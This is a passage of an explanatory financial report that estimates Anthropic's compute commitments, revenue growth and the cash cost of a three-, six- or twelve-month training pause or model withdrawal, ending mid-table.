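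Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and others between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. The price depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it and whether certain conditions are met. A pause in 2027 would come before any of this capacity arrived.

### Why the published totals run from $475 billion to $900.9 billion

Journalists have reported at least half a dozen totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. Most of the differences come from which contracts each total includes.

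| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | September 29 | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, AMD and the Broadcom leases, from the confidential draft |
| $475bn | October 26 | Cloud computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda |
| $542bn to $567bn | October 26 | $417bn of contracts with various providers, plus the later TPU purchases |
| $750bn | October 26 | The $475bn of cloud computing, plus chip deals |
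| $895.4bn | November 2 | All purchase and lease obligations |
| $900.9bn | November 10 | The same, updated |

The six amounts in the draft add up to exactly $518 billion. Reuters reported that about 80% of that total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, and the contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom together make up that 80%. The draft listed $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI, and Anthropic signed for more afterwards.

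The $475 billion total comes from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It includes $389.9 billion for the four largest cloud suppliers, which combines the October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft with the full ceiling for SpaceXAI. The total therefore mixes money Anthropic must pay with money it can avoid. Kahn gets to $750 billion by including chip deals. The $125.2 billion lease and the top estimate for the later TPU purchases would account for almost exactly the difference.

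The two November totals are the broadest. Excluding the later TPU purchases, the contracts named in this section add up to about $657 billion, some $238 billion less than the November 2 total. Data-centre leases could account for much of the gap, since some of the obligations run until 2045.

It isn't clear whether the November totals include the TPU purchases. Anthropic left the purchases out of its table of contractual obligations, but the table covers much less than the total does. Cape Fear Advisors note that it shows only $29.2 billion for 2027, because many leases have not started. If the purchases come on top of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic's commitments are between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

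### When the bills fall due

In the year after September 30, 2026, Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, about 80% more than the $9.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. A pause that began now would therefore coincide with a steep rise in these payments.

The company projects $451.6 billion of costs by the end of 2030. This appears to include the first year's $70.7 billion, which would leave about $381 billion for the following 39 months, or $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion, roughly, would average $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. If these projections hold, Anthropic would owe much more for computing during a one-year pause in 2029 than during one in 2027.

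About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total is conditional or can be terminated. This amount overlaps with the other sums, so adding it to them would count some of the money twice. Nearly all of it falls after September 2027, with only $4.3 billion in the first year's bill, which was $69.8 billion in that version of the filing.

The $213.8 billion probably leaves out most of the SpaceXAI spending. If Anthropic kept that capacity, it would pay about $12 billion between June and September 2027 alone, nearly three times the $4.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors also lists SpaceXAI separately from the conditional contracts.

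They attribute about $45.8 billion of the first year's bill to longer-term contracts. Subtracting the $4.3 billion of conditional spending as well leaves $19.7 billion, close to what SpaceXAI would charge if Anthropic left at the first opportunity. Anthropic may therefore have counted the SpaceXAI contracts only up to the earliest date it could leave them. If so, giving notice would hardly reduce the $70.7 billion, and staying past that date would increase it.

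At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. According to EconoTimes, he said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. That's a sensible margin for slow sales, but a long pause could produce a worse result than the scenario allows for.

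### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed with the prospectus. According to Rijo, the hidden details include prices per set of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, the capacity measures attached to Amazon's, and several prices at which debt converts into shares. Securities rules let a company hide such details if it treats them as confidential and considers them not material to investors.

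The cloud contracts don't seem to be among the 33 exhibits filed in October. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes a chip lease and five financing agreements, but no hosting contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Investors have had to rely on Anthropic's summary of the cloud contracts.

This matters most if a government orders the pause. Commercial contracts often excuse a party when a law or disaster prevents it from doing its part, but such clauses commonly still require it to pay what it owes. The exceptions to the Google and Amazon true-ups might or might not cover a government order. The exits Anthropic has described cover only a supplier's breach and undelivered capacity. Anthropic would have a weaker claim to relief if it paused voluntarily, because nobody would have prevented it from using the chips.

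### What a pause could shed, and what Anthropic could do with the rest

Anthropic could choose to leave its SpaceXAI contract and cancel its Lambda contract, which would remove about $125 billion, or 14% of the November 2 total. Most of the other conditional contracts give it less freedom than the word "conditional" suggests. If Nscale finds its financing, for example, Anthropic cannot leave that contract just because it has decided to pause.

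If every conditional contract fell through and Anthropic also ended its contract with SpaceXAI, it could avoid paying up to about $304 billion. It would still owe around $590 billion over almost 20 years.

Under Anthropic Direct, its programme for dedicated data centres, Anthropic secures buildings and power early but waits to order chips until it has a clearer idea of its needs. During a pause it could also delay those orders, which would keep the $900.9 billion from growing but would not reduce it.

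Anthropic could use idle training chips to serve customers. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits come with cheaper subscriptions and don't reflect a shortage of chips, but the gap suggests that Anthropic could sell more if it had more capacity. Its software already moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which should make it easier to switch chips from training to serving customers.

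However, a pause may leave far more computing capacity idle than customers want. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while Zinner's figures imply a total computing bill of about $9.0 billion. If research and training took most of the rest, customers would have to use almost four times as much computing as they did then to take up the idle capacity. The exact split is doubtful because Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, more than Zinner's total. On either account, research used much more computing than customers did. Anthropic would also need some of that capacity for safety research during a pause.

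Anthropic might rent out the computing power it could not use. Its suppliers would have to agree, unless the contracts already allow subletting. Nvidia chips would probably be easier to rent out than TPUs, because more companies have software that runs on them. If Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would be likely customers, and renting chips to them could speed up the training that Anthropic was trying to slow because it thought the work was dangerous.

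The suppliers might also agree to new terms. Google or Amazon could let Anthropic use less now and more later, or rent its unused capacity to another customer and credit Anthropic for the rent. Both own large stakes in the company, so they have a reason to keep it solvent. The chip leases would be harder to change, because the banks and funds behind them lent money against fixed rent payments. Broadcom would benefit from finding another user for the chips, since it has promised to support their value.

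Without such a deal, Anthropic would have to keep paying Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the owners of the leased chips. It owes them about $437 billion under the contracts in the table, less the price of any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Withholding payment would be a poor way to save money, because a default could make much of the chip rent due early.

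## How fast are Anthropic's sales growing, and how much do they depend on new models?

Anthropic sold $17.0 billion of AI services in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. A full year at that pace would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the roughly $70 billion it expects to pay suppliers in the year from September 30. The company has to keep growing or draw on its savings.

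### The revenue record

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, it mostly used run-rate revenue to describe its growth. It calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times one month's subscription fees, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026).

| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87m |
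| Start of 2025 | about $1bn |
| August 2025 | over $5bn |
| End of 2025 | about $9bn |
| February 2026 | $14bn |
| March 2026 | $19bn |
| April 2026 | $30bn |
| May 2026 | $47bn |
| End of July 2026 | $65bn |
| End of October 2026 | $80bn (outside estimate) |

Anthropic (2025) announced the two figures for early and mid-2025, and Willison (2026) collected several of the later ones from the company's press releases. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* supplies most of the remaining figures. The October figure is an estimate from the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, because Anthropic left that number blank in its filings of October 26 and November 2.

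This year the run rate has been a fair guide to sales. Four times the second quarter's sales is $46.2 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced in May. The run rate is a much poorer guide to past sales. The accounts show $4.6 billion for 2025, about half the run rate at the end of that year. Quartz's figure of $10 billion for 2025 was too high, and was probably also a run rate.

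| Quarter | Sales | Rise on previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0bn | $0.7bn | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $2.7bn | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $6.8bn | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $5.4bn | 47% |

Sales in the first half of 2026 were $16.3 billion. Third-quarter sales were $16.956 billion, according to the November 2 filing quoted by Rijo. Early press reports had put them at $16.8 billion.

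About 48% of Anthropic's first-half sales went through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost, so its reported sales are higher than if it counted only the money it kept.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Until this summer, most forecasts of Anthropic's revenue were too low. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Anthropic had told investors its run rate could reach $70 billion by 2028. If Sacra's estimate is right, Anthropic passed that level between July and October 2026.

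Anthropic also beat its forecasts for the second quarter. It had expected sales of $10.9 billion, according to Martin Cid Magazine, and an operating profit of about $559 million, according to The State of AI. Actual sales were $11.6 billion, and operating profit was $974 million. In June, PitchBook estimated that existing customers were spending about 140% of what they had spent a year earlier, and 170% at most, but Anthropic's prospectus puts the figure at about 900%.

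The third quarter was the first real disappointment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, raised its central forecast for Anthropic's May 2027 run rate to $140 billion in August, then cut it to $112 billion in October after the third-quarter figures came out. In November it raised the forecast to $128 billion, with a range of $92 billion to $188 billion, which is very wide for a date six months away.

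Investors are counting on much more growth. An August report on Euronext's website tied the value of the listing to a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. If fourth-quarter sales match Sacra's October estimate, Anthropic will sell about $53 billion this year and would have to grow by roughly 90% a year to meet that forecast. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion, and the shares now trade well above that valuation.

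Anthropic tells investors that it does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates, and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all," according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The second statement is standard legal caution.

### Profit, loss and cash

Anthropic's operating result, which leaves out financing and tax, has been close to break-even for most of the year.

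| Quarter | Sales | Computing and infrastructure | Sales per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | −$1.7bn |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$1.0bn |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | −$0.6bn |

The second quarter was the only profitable one of the last seven. In the third, expensive short-term computing and the charges for matching employees' donations pushed the company back into a loss. Without the donation charges and employees' stock pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A press figure of 11% came out before the amended filing.

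The net losses are far larger, and news reports give different totals because they cover different periods. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, a total of $104.0 billion over nine months. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing account for $94.3 billion of that.

This is a loss on paper because Anthropic records the notes at their current value, which rose with its own valuation this year. When a holder converts a note, shares replace the debt. Mowshowitz says the notes have, in practice, already been converted.

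In the first half, revaluation and the operating loss account for all but about $7.7 billion of the net loss. The rest must come from other items outside operations, such as interest, other financing charges and tax.

If a pause lowered Anthropic's share price, the same accounting rule would raise its reported profit. Amazon's unconverted notes cover about 1.5 billion shares, so if Anthropic keeps valuing them this way, each $10 fall in the share price would add about $15 billion to reported profit. A pause that hurt the business could therefore produce a record profit on paper, which would make net income a poor measure of the damage.

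Cash flow is a more useful measure than the operating loss. Sacra puts Anthropic's cash from operations at $6.6 billion for the first nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. About $2.7 billion of it came in the third quarter, despite the operating loss, partly because the donation charges and stock pay did not use cash. Cash from operations leaves out money spent on buildings and equipment.

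Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30 and could borrow another $14.8 billion. That was before it sold shares to the public in November.

### How much computing goes to customers

*Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts $2.4 billion of computing for customers and $9.7 billion for research in the first half. The $9.7 billion can't be computing alone, because it exceeds the $8.945 billion that the filing gives for all computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It would make more sense as the whole research budget, including salaries.

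If the $2.4 billion is right, about $6.5 billion, or 73% of the total, went on training, experiments and other internal work. The $2.4 billion looks low, though, because it implies a very large fall in the cost of serving customers relative to sales. Kahn reports that this cost rose by 135% in a year when sales rose fourteenfold, so it would have fallen from about 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of sales. Models that are cheaper to run and better prices could explain some of that fall.

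PitchBook's estimate from June, by contrast, looks too low. It put the second-quarter gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of providing the service, at about 44%. That implies direct costs of $6.5 billion in a quarter when Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its computing. The estimate could be right only if much of the direct cost was something other than computing.

So 73% is best read as an upper limit on the share of computing that did not serve customers in the first half. A pause in training could leave that computing idle.

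### How customers buy

Businesses and developers mostly pay by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. In the first half, usage fees brought in $13.1 billion, about 80% of sales, and subscriptions brought in $3.2 billion. The split had barely changed by September.

A customer's bill depends on the model as well as the amount of work. At the list prices Sacra gives, having an agent read 5 million tokens of a company's software and write 200,000 tokens of changes costs $12 with Sonnet 5.5, $24 with Opus 5.5 and $60 with Fable 5.1, before discounts. Customers using Fable 5.1 can therefore cut their bills by more than half by switching to a cheaper Claude model.

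Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment and can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

On June 30, customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of sales that Anthropic had not yet delivered. By September 30 this had risen to $13.8 billion, about eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that usage affects when Anthropic can record this money as revenue, so even these sales may come in slowly. Anthropic is trying to lengthen its contracts by offering cheaper tokens to companies that promise a minimum spend over several years.

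Anthropic's customer base is broad. More than 11,900 customers spent $100,000 or more in the year to September, and they provided 74% of sales. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers provided about 25% of sales in the first nine months and 21% in the third quarter alone, and none accounted for more than 10% over the nine months.

The retention figure of 900% means that a group of customers that spent $1 million a year ago now spends about $9 million. If those customers returned to last year's level of use, Anthropic would lose almost 90% of its revenue from them, even if none of them cancelled.

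### Did weaker models cause the slow third quarter?

The third quarter is the best test so far of what happens when Anthropic falls behind. Sales growth dropped from 144% to 47%. Sales also rose by fewer dollars, so the larger starting point does not explain all of the slowdown.

Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to the models. He says people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, the models' poor quarter slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reduce its existing sales. If sales had risen by as many dollars as in the second quarter, they would have been $1.4 billion, or 8%, higher. If they had grown by another 144%, they would have been $11.2 billion higher, though hardly anyone could have expected that rate two quarters in a row.

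Anthropic's 2025 sales give little support to claims, which Mowshowitz also mentions, that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic sold more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, and sales grew by only 48% in the fourth quarter. Growth seems to come in bursts that don't depend on the season.

A shortage of computing is a stronger explanation. Anthropic says it has had less capacity than it needed, and Rolfes argues in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* that without computing capacity the company has nothing to sell. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term computing also suggests that it badly wanted more. If customers were already waiting for capacity, weaker models might have reduced the number waiting without reducing sales. The third-quarter results would then understate how much model quality matters.

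But Anthropic also cut its prices, even though demand exceeded supply. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, sales would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to lower its own prices.

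Customers were also paying attention to how much they spent. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, published around the start of June, found that AI investments had not delivered the expected value. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) adds that some companies were looking into cheaper models. Concern about spending could have hurt any AI company, whereas Mowshowitz describes a quarter in which Anthropic did badly compared with OpenAI.

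Anthropic also lost some business on purpose, because it is cutting off customers who broke its rules. It estimates that these customers provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The government's suspension of its two best models is a less likely cause, because it ran from June 12 to July 1, almost entirely in the second quarter.

The limited data from outside the company is consistent with the view that Anthropic lost ground. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models and has no obvious reason to favour one of them. In the week ending August 18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third there by tokens processed and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that tokens do not translate directly into spending, and OpenAI had been cutting its prices aggressively, so the gap in revenue may have been smaller or even in Anthropic's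 favour.

FutureSearch quotes a much better figure from Menlo Ventures, which puts Anthropic's share of spending on AI models for coding at 54%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it is not a disinterested source.

Individual customers do switch AI suppliers. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Cursor, a programming-tool company that SpaceX bought in August, has built its own model on top of a Chinese one. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The move had little to do with model quality.

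A new model does not seem to restore rapid growth immediately. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22. Sacra estimates that the company's revenue run rate rose 23% from the end of July to the end of October, or about 7% a month, compared with more than 50% between April and May. Five weeks may be too short to show the model's full effect, and Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

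Weaker models and scarce computing most likely both held back sales, though the evidence does not show how much each contributed. Total sales did not fall during the one quarter of relative weakness, but demand across the market was growing very quickly. A company that stayed behind for a year would be at greater risk of losing sales, because customers would have had several chances to compare models and renegotiate.

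### How long a model keeps its price

Anthropic's prices also suggest how much a lead is worth. For four generations, it charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus, its top line of models. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a tier above Opus, at $50. Customers were evidently willing to pay double for a better model, at least for some work.

That advantage over cheaper models was short-lived, at least on one test. Fable 5, Anthropic's June flagship, scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on difficult programming tasks. Fifteen weeks later, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% at a price of $20, which was 60% lower than Fable 5's.

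Anthropic still charged $50 for Fable 5.1, an updated version, so regular improvements may help it hold the higher price. But FutureSearch expects the price of Anthropic's top model to fall. In November it lowered its central forecast for next May from $50 to $40.

An unchanged Fable 5 would probably have been hard to sell at $50 by the autumn, even to customers who never considered a competitor. However, test scores don't measure sales, and customers may stay with an older model because it works well with their software.

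Programmers are likely to notice such differences early, since they can run the same task on two models and compare the results. Their spending matters a great deal to Anthropic. FutureSearch reports that the run rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $500 million in September 2025 to $8 billion in May 2026, and that outside trackers put it near $15 billion by August. That would be more than a fifth of the company's total run rate. Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure for Claude Code.

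### What Anthropic tells investors it needs

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its computing commitments.

Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that helps to build better AI, which the company calls "closing the loop" and Mowshowitz identifies as the core of the plan. Claude would do more and more of the research and engineering behind the next Claude, which would arrive sooner and do the same for its successor. Better models would attract more customers, whose fees would pay for more computing. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop.

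Like any company raising money, Anthropic had reason to stress growth in its prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks it also played down how much it would give up for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal business. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic has led shareholders to expect than of what it would do in an emergency.

But under the plan, a pause would directly conflict with those expectations. The Responsible Scaling Policy lists AI that dramatically speeds up AI research among the dangers that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has told shareholders that it needs such AI to compete. If it paused only that research, it could keep selling Claude but would give up what it describes as its way of staying ahead.

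## What would a pause of three, six or twelve months cost Anthropic?

Anthropic could pay for a year-long pause in training with the money it already has, even if customers left quickly. It would have more difficulty afterwards, with fewer customers, an older model and much larger computing bills.

The estimates below come from a simple cash model. It is this reference's own, not a forecast by Anthropic or its analysts:

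*Cash at the end = cash at the start + sales − computing bills − other costs*

The model assumes that only Anthropic pauses, so customers can leave for rivals' newer models. Sales start from $5.6 billion a month, the average for the third quarter, and shrink by a fraction *d* each month. Sales in the *n*th month are therefore $5.6 billion × (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 3%, Anthropic sells $5.4 billion in the first month, $5.3 billion in the second and $3.9 billion in the twelfth.

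Anthropic's total sales kept growing through its weak third quarter, which suggests a low value for *d*, but the company has never gone a year without releasing a new model. The calculation therefore uses three values for *d*. At 0, no sales are lost. At 3%, monthly sales are 31% lower after a year, and at 10% they are 72% lower.

### Twelve months without training

The model's year starts on September 30, 2026, to match the $70.7 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, that fall due over the following twelve months.

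Anthropic's other cash costs, which include salaries, marketing and cloud marketplaces' fees, were $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18.5 billion a year. That is what remains of $17.5 billion in operating expenses after subtracting $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure and two expenses that did not use cash, $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations and about $1.0 billion of stock pay. The stock pay figure follows from the adjusted operating income of $2.463 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

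Anthropic also buys some property and equipment of its own, but it spent only $482 million on this in the first half, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). At that rate, other costs come to about $19.5 billion a year.

The model starts with $248 billion in cash. That is the $131.9 billion Anthropic held on September 30 plus the $117.6 billion it received from the listing and the private sale, minus an allowance of about $1.5 billion for fees.

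| Twelve-month training pause | *d* = 0 | *d* = 3% | *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $67.2bn | $55.4bn | $36.2bn |
| Computing bills | $70.7bn | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| Shortfall before other costs | $3.5bn | $15.3bn | $34.5bn |
| Other costs | $19.5bn | $19.5bn | $19.5bn |
| Cash used | $23.0bn | $34.8bn | $54.0bn |
| Cash left | $225bn | $213bn | $194bn |

In the worst case, a twelve-month pause would use 22% of Anthropic's cash. Without the money from its listing, Anthropic could still have paid for the pause and had about $78 billion left.

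Much of the cash Anthropic would use during a pause would have little to do with the pause. It would use $23 billion even if it kept every customer, because its computing bills are rising from an annual rate of $39.5 billion in the third quarter to $70.7 billion. If computing costs stayed at the third-quarter rate, the same sales would leave it with about $8 billion.

Still, in the 3% case Anthropic would use more than three times as much cash in a year as it had used since its founding. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left, so it had used about $10 billion.

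### What a training pause would save

The model includes no savings on computing from a pause, because Anthropic owes most of the $70.7 billion whether or not it trains anything. Ending the SpaceXAI contract early would probably save little, because the total already appears to count payments only up to the earliest exit date.

The larger saving is on computing that Anthropic has not yet ordered. Its computing costs have been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If they kept growing at that rate from the third quarter, Anthropic would spend about $101 billion over the next four quarters, some $30 billion more than it has committed to spend. If it stopped training, it could do without much of that extra capacity.

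Anthropic could also rent out chips left idle by a pause. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's computing in the first half served customers. If the split stayed the same, about $47 billion of the coming year's computing would go to research and training. Anthropic would recover $4.7 billion by renting out a tenth of this at cost. It would have to rent out about three-quarters to cover the whole $34.8 billion of the 3% case.

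Anthropic would do far better by using the idle capacity to sell more Claude. In the first half, it made more than $5 of sales for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. A tenth of the idle capacity could therefore support about $25 billion of extra sales a year, if customers wanted that much at current prices. Some customers already run into usage limits, so sales might even rise in the first weeks of a pause. But the longer Anthropic paused alone, the fewer customers would still want Claude.

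### Three and six months

For shorter pauses, the model spreads the year's bills evenly.

| Cash used in a training pause | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | $5.8bn | $11.5bn | $23.0bn |
| *d* = 3% | $6.7bn | $14.9bn | $34.8bn |
| *d* = 10% | $8.9bn | $21.5bn | $54.0bn |

Lost sales would grow faster than the length of the pause. If Anthropic lost 3% of its customers a month, it would lose $1.0 billion of sales in three months, $3.4 billion in six and $11.8 billion in twelve. The twelve-month loss is about twelve times the three-month loss, although the pause is only four times as long, because each month would start with fewer customers than the last.

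A constant *d* probably overstates the cost of a short pause, because companies need time to test another model and move their software to it, and a rival may not release anything much better in the first few weeks. If Anthropic lost no sales for three months and then 5% a month for nine, it would sell $56.1 billion over the year. That is almost the same as with a steady 3% monthly loss, but it would lose no sales in a three-month pause.

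A longer pause would also leave Anthropic restarting from lower sales. If sales fell 3% a month, they would be $5.1 billion a month after three months, not far below the third quarter's level, and $3.9 billion after twelve. Ending the pause would not by itself bring back the lost customers.

### Holding back or withdrawing a model

If Anthropic held back every new model, customers would see Claude age while competitors offered newer products, as they would in a training pause. Sales would probably fall at about the same rate. Computing would cost more than in a training pause, because research would continue and might need capacity beyond the $70.7 billion. But Anthropic would have better models ready to sell as soon as the hold ended.

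Holding back one model while releasing others should cost less than a full pause. The estimate below uses a *d* of 1%. This is a guess, which assumes that only customers who want the best model have a reason to leave and that they would leave slowly.

Withdrawing the best model needs a different calculation, because Anthropic would lose sales immediately. If that model brings in 40% of sales, half of its work goes to rivals, and the other half moves to a cheaper Claude at 40% of the price (roughly the price of Opus 5.5 relative to Fable 5.1), Anthropic would lose 32% of its sales at once, or $1.8 billion a month. In this calculation, the remaining sales then shrink by 3% a month.

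| Cash used | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back one model (*d* = 1%) | $6.1bn | $12.7bn | $27.2bn |
| Withdrawing the best model | $11.8bn | $24.5bn | $52.5bn |

A three-month withdrawal would use more cash than a three-month training pause in which customers left at 10% a month. Over twelve months the two would use about the same amount, because most of the damage from a withdrawal would happen on the first day.

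The weakest assumption here is that the best model brings in 40% of sales. If it brought in only 20%, a twelve-month withdrawal would use $43.6 billion instead of $52.5 billion. The government's June suspension of Anthropic's two strongest models doesn't help much in choosing between the two percentages, because it lasted less than three weeks and began three days after the release of Fable 5, before many customers could have come to depend on it.

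Anthropic could afford any of these pauses, even one lasting a year, so lack of cash would be a poor reason to keep selling a dangerous model.

### Growth, staff and other costs outside the cash balance

The model compares a pause with flat sales, but Anthropic's sales have been growing. Cape Fear Advisors projected sales of $81.7 billion over the next four quarters if the quarterly growth rate keeps falling by about two-thirds each quarter, and $193.6 billion if it stays at 47%.

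| Sales forgone in a training pause (*d* = 3%) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the slower path | $4bn | $10bn | $26bn |
| Compared with the faster path | $9bn | $31bn | $138bn |

The faster path is hard to believe, because Anthropic would have to sell almost $79 billion in the last quarter. Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate at the end of October is much closer to the slower path. Anthropic would have spent some of the lost revenue on computing and fees, so it would lose less profit than revenue. But even on the slower path, a year's pause would cost Anthropic more in missed growth than in departing customers.

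#### The share price

A 30% fall from the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion would cost shareholders and option holders $450 billion, more than eight times the cash used in the worst training pause.

Anthropic itself would lose nothing until it needed to sell more shares or pay staff with them. To raise $54 billion at the December 3 price of $119.68, it would have to sell about 450 million shares, or 3.4% of those already issued, and at half that price it would have to sell twice as many. Investors had become less willing to pay high prices even before any long pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the listing valued Anthropic below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had cut its own target to $1.25 trillion.

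#### Borrowing

If Anthropic saved cash by paying its chip rent with the full $42 billion of Broadcom notes, it would owe about $55 billion after three years at the normal interest rate, or about $62 billion at the higher rate for notes issued during a breach.

A long pause by Anthropic alone could also make it miss Google's revenue targets and lose some of the further $35 billion that Google and Amazon have conditionally promised. The model excludes this money, so losing it would not change the tables, but Anthropic would have less to fall back on.

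#### Staff

Some researchers joined Anthropic to build advanced models, and rivals would try to hire them during a pause. Others might be more willing to stay at a company that had kept its word. Employees who hold one class of voting stock lose it if they join a competitor, which may discourage a few people from leaving.

A lower share price would also make stock pay less attractive. Anthropic's stock pay cost about $1.0 billion in the third quarter, so replacing all of it with cash would add about $4 billion a year to the company's cash spending, which it could easily afford. Money would help less if a whole research team left, because replacements would need time to learn how Anthropic trains its models.

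#### Catching up

Anthropic could be behind for much longer than the pause itself. If it stopped for twelve months and then improved its models at the same speed as its rivals, it would stay twelve months behind indefinitely. To catch up, it would have to move faster than they did:

*Months to catch up = length of the pause ÷ (Anthropic's speed compared with its rivals' − 1)*

If Anthropic worked 50% faster than its rivals after a twelve-month pause, it would catch up in 24 months. If it worked twice as fast, it would catch up in 12. After a three-month pause, it would catch up in six months if it worked 50% faster.

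Anthropic might manage such a pace for a while. It could copy methods that rivals had published, and it would already have the chips. But rivals would be using better AI to do their research, an advantage that Anthropic's own business plan relies on. If that plan is right about how AI progress works, catching up would get harder the longer Anthropic waited.

### When a pause would stop being affordable

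Anthropic's bills rise steeply after the first year, to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. One reason is that by June 30, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub.

With other costs unchanged, Anthropic would need about $137 billion of sales a year to break even during that period, twice what it sells now. If it stopped training in October 2026 and never resumed, its $248 billion would run out:

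- at the end of 2030 if sales stayed flat;
- in autumn 2029 if they shrank by 3% a month;
- in spring 2029 if they shrank by 10% a month.

The last two dates are only about six months apart because, by 2029, the bills would be so much larger than sales that the speed at which customers had left would make little difference.

A temporary pause is affordable if sales can recover before the money runs out. Suppose first that customers stop leaving on the day training resumes. With *d* at 3%, Anthropic's sales would have to grow by 5% a year after a three-month pause, 11% after six months and 27% after twelve to keep it solvent until the end of 2030. Its investors are counting on growth of about 90% a year, so all three rates look manageable. But with *d* at 10%, sales would have to more than double each year after a twelve-month pause.

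Customers would probably keep leaving after Anthropic restarted its research, because it would not yet have a competitive model. The next table assumes that they leave at 3% a month until Anthropic catches up, and that Anthropic works 50% faster than its rivals until then.

| Pause | Caught up after | Cash left then | Monthly sales then | Yearly growth needed from then to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
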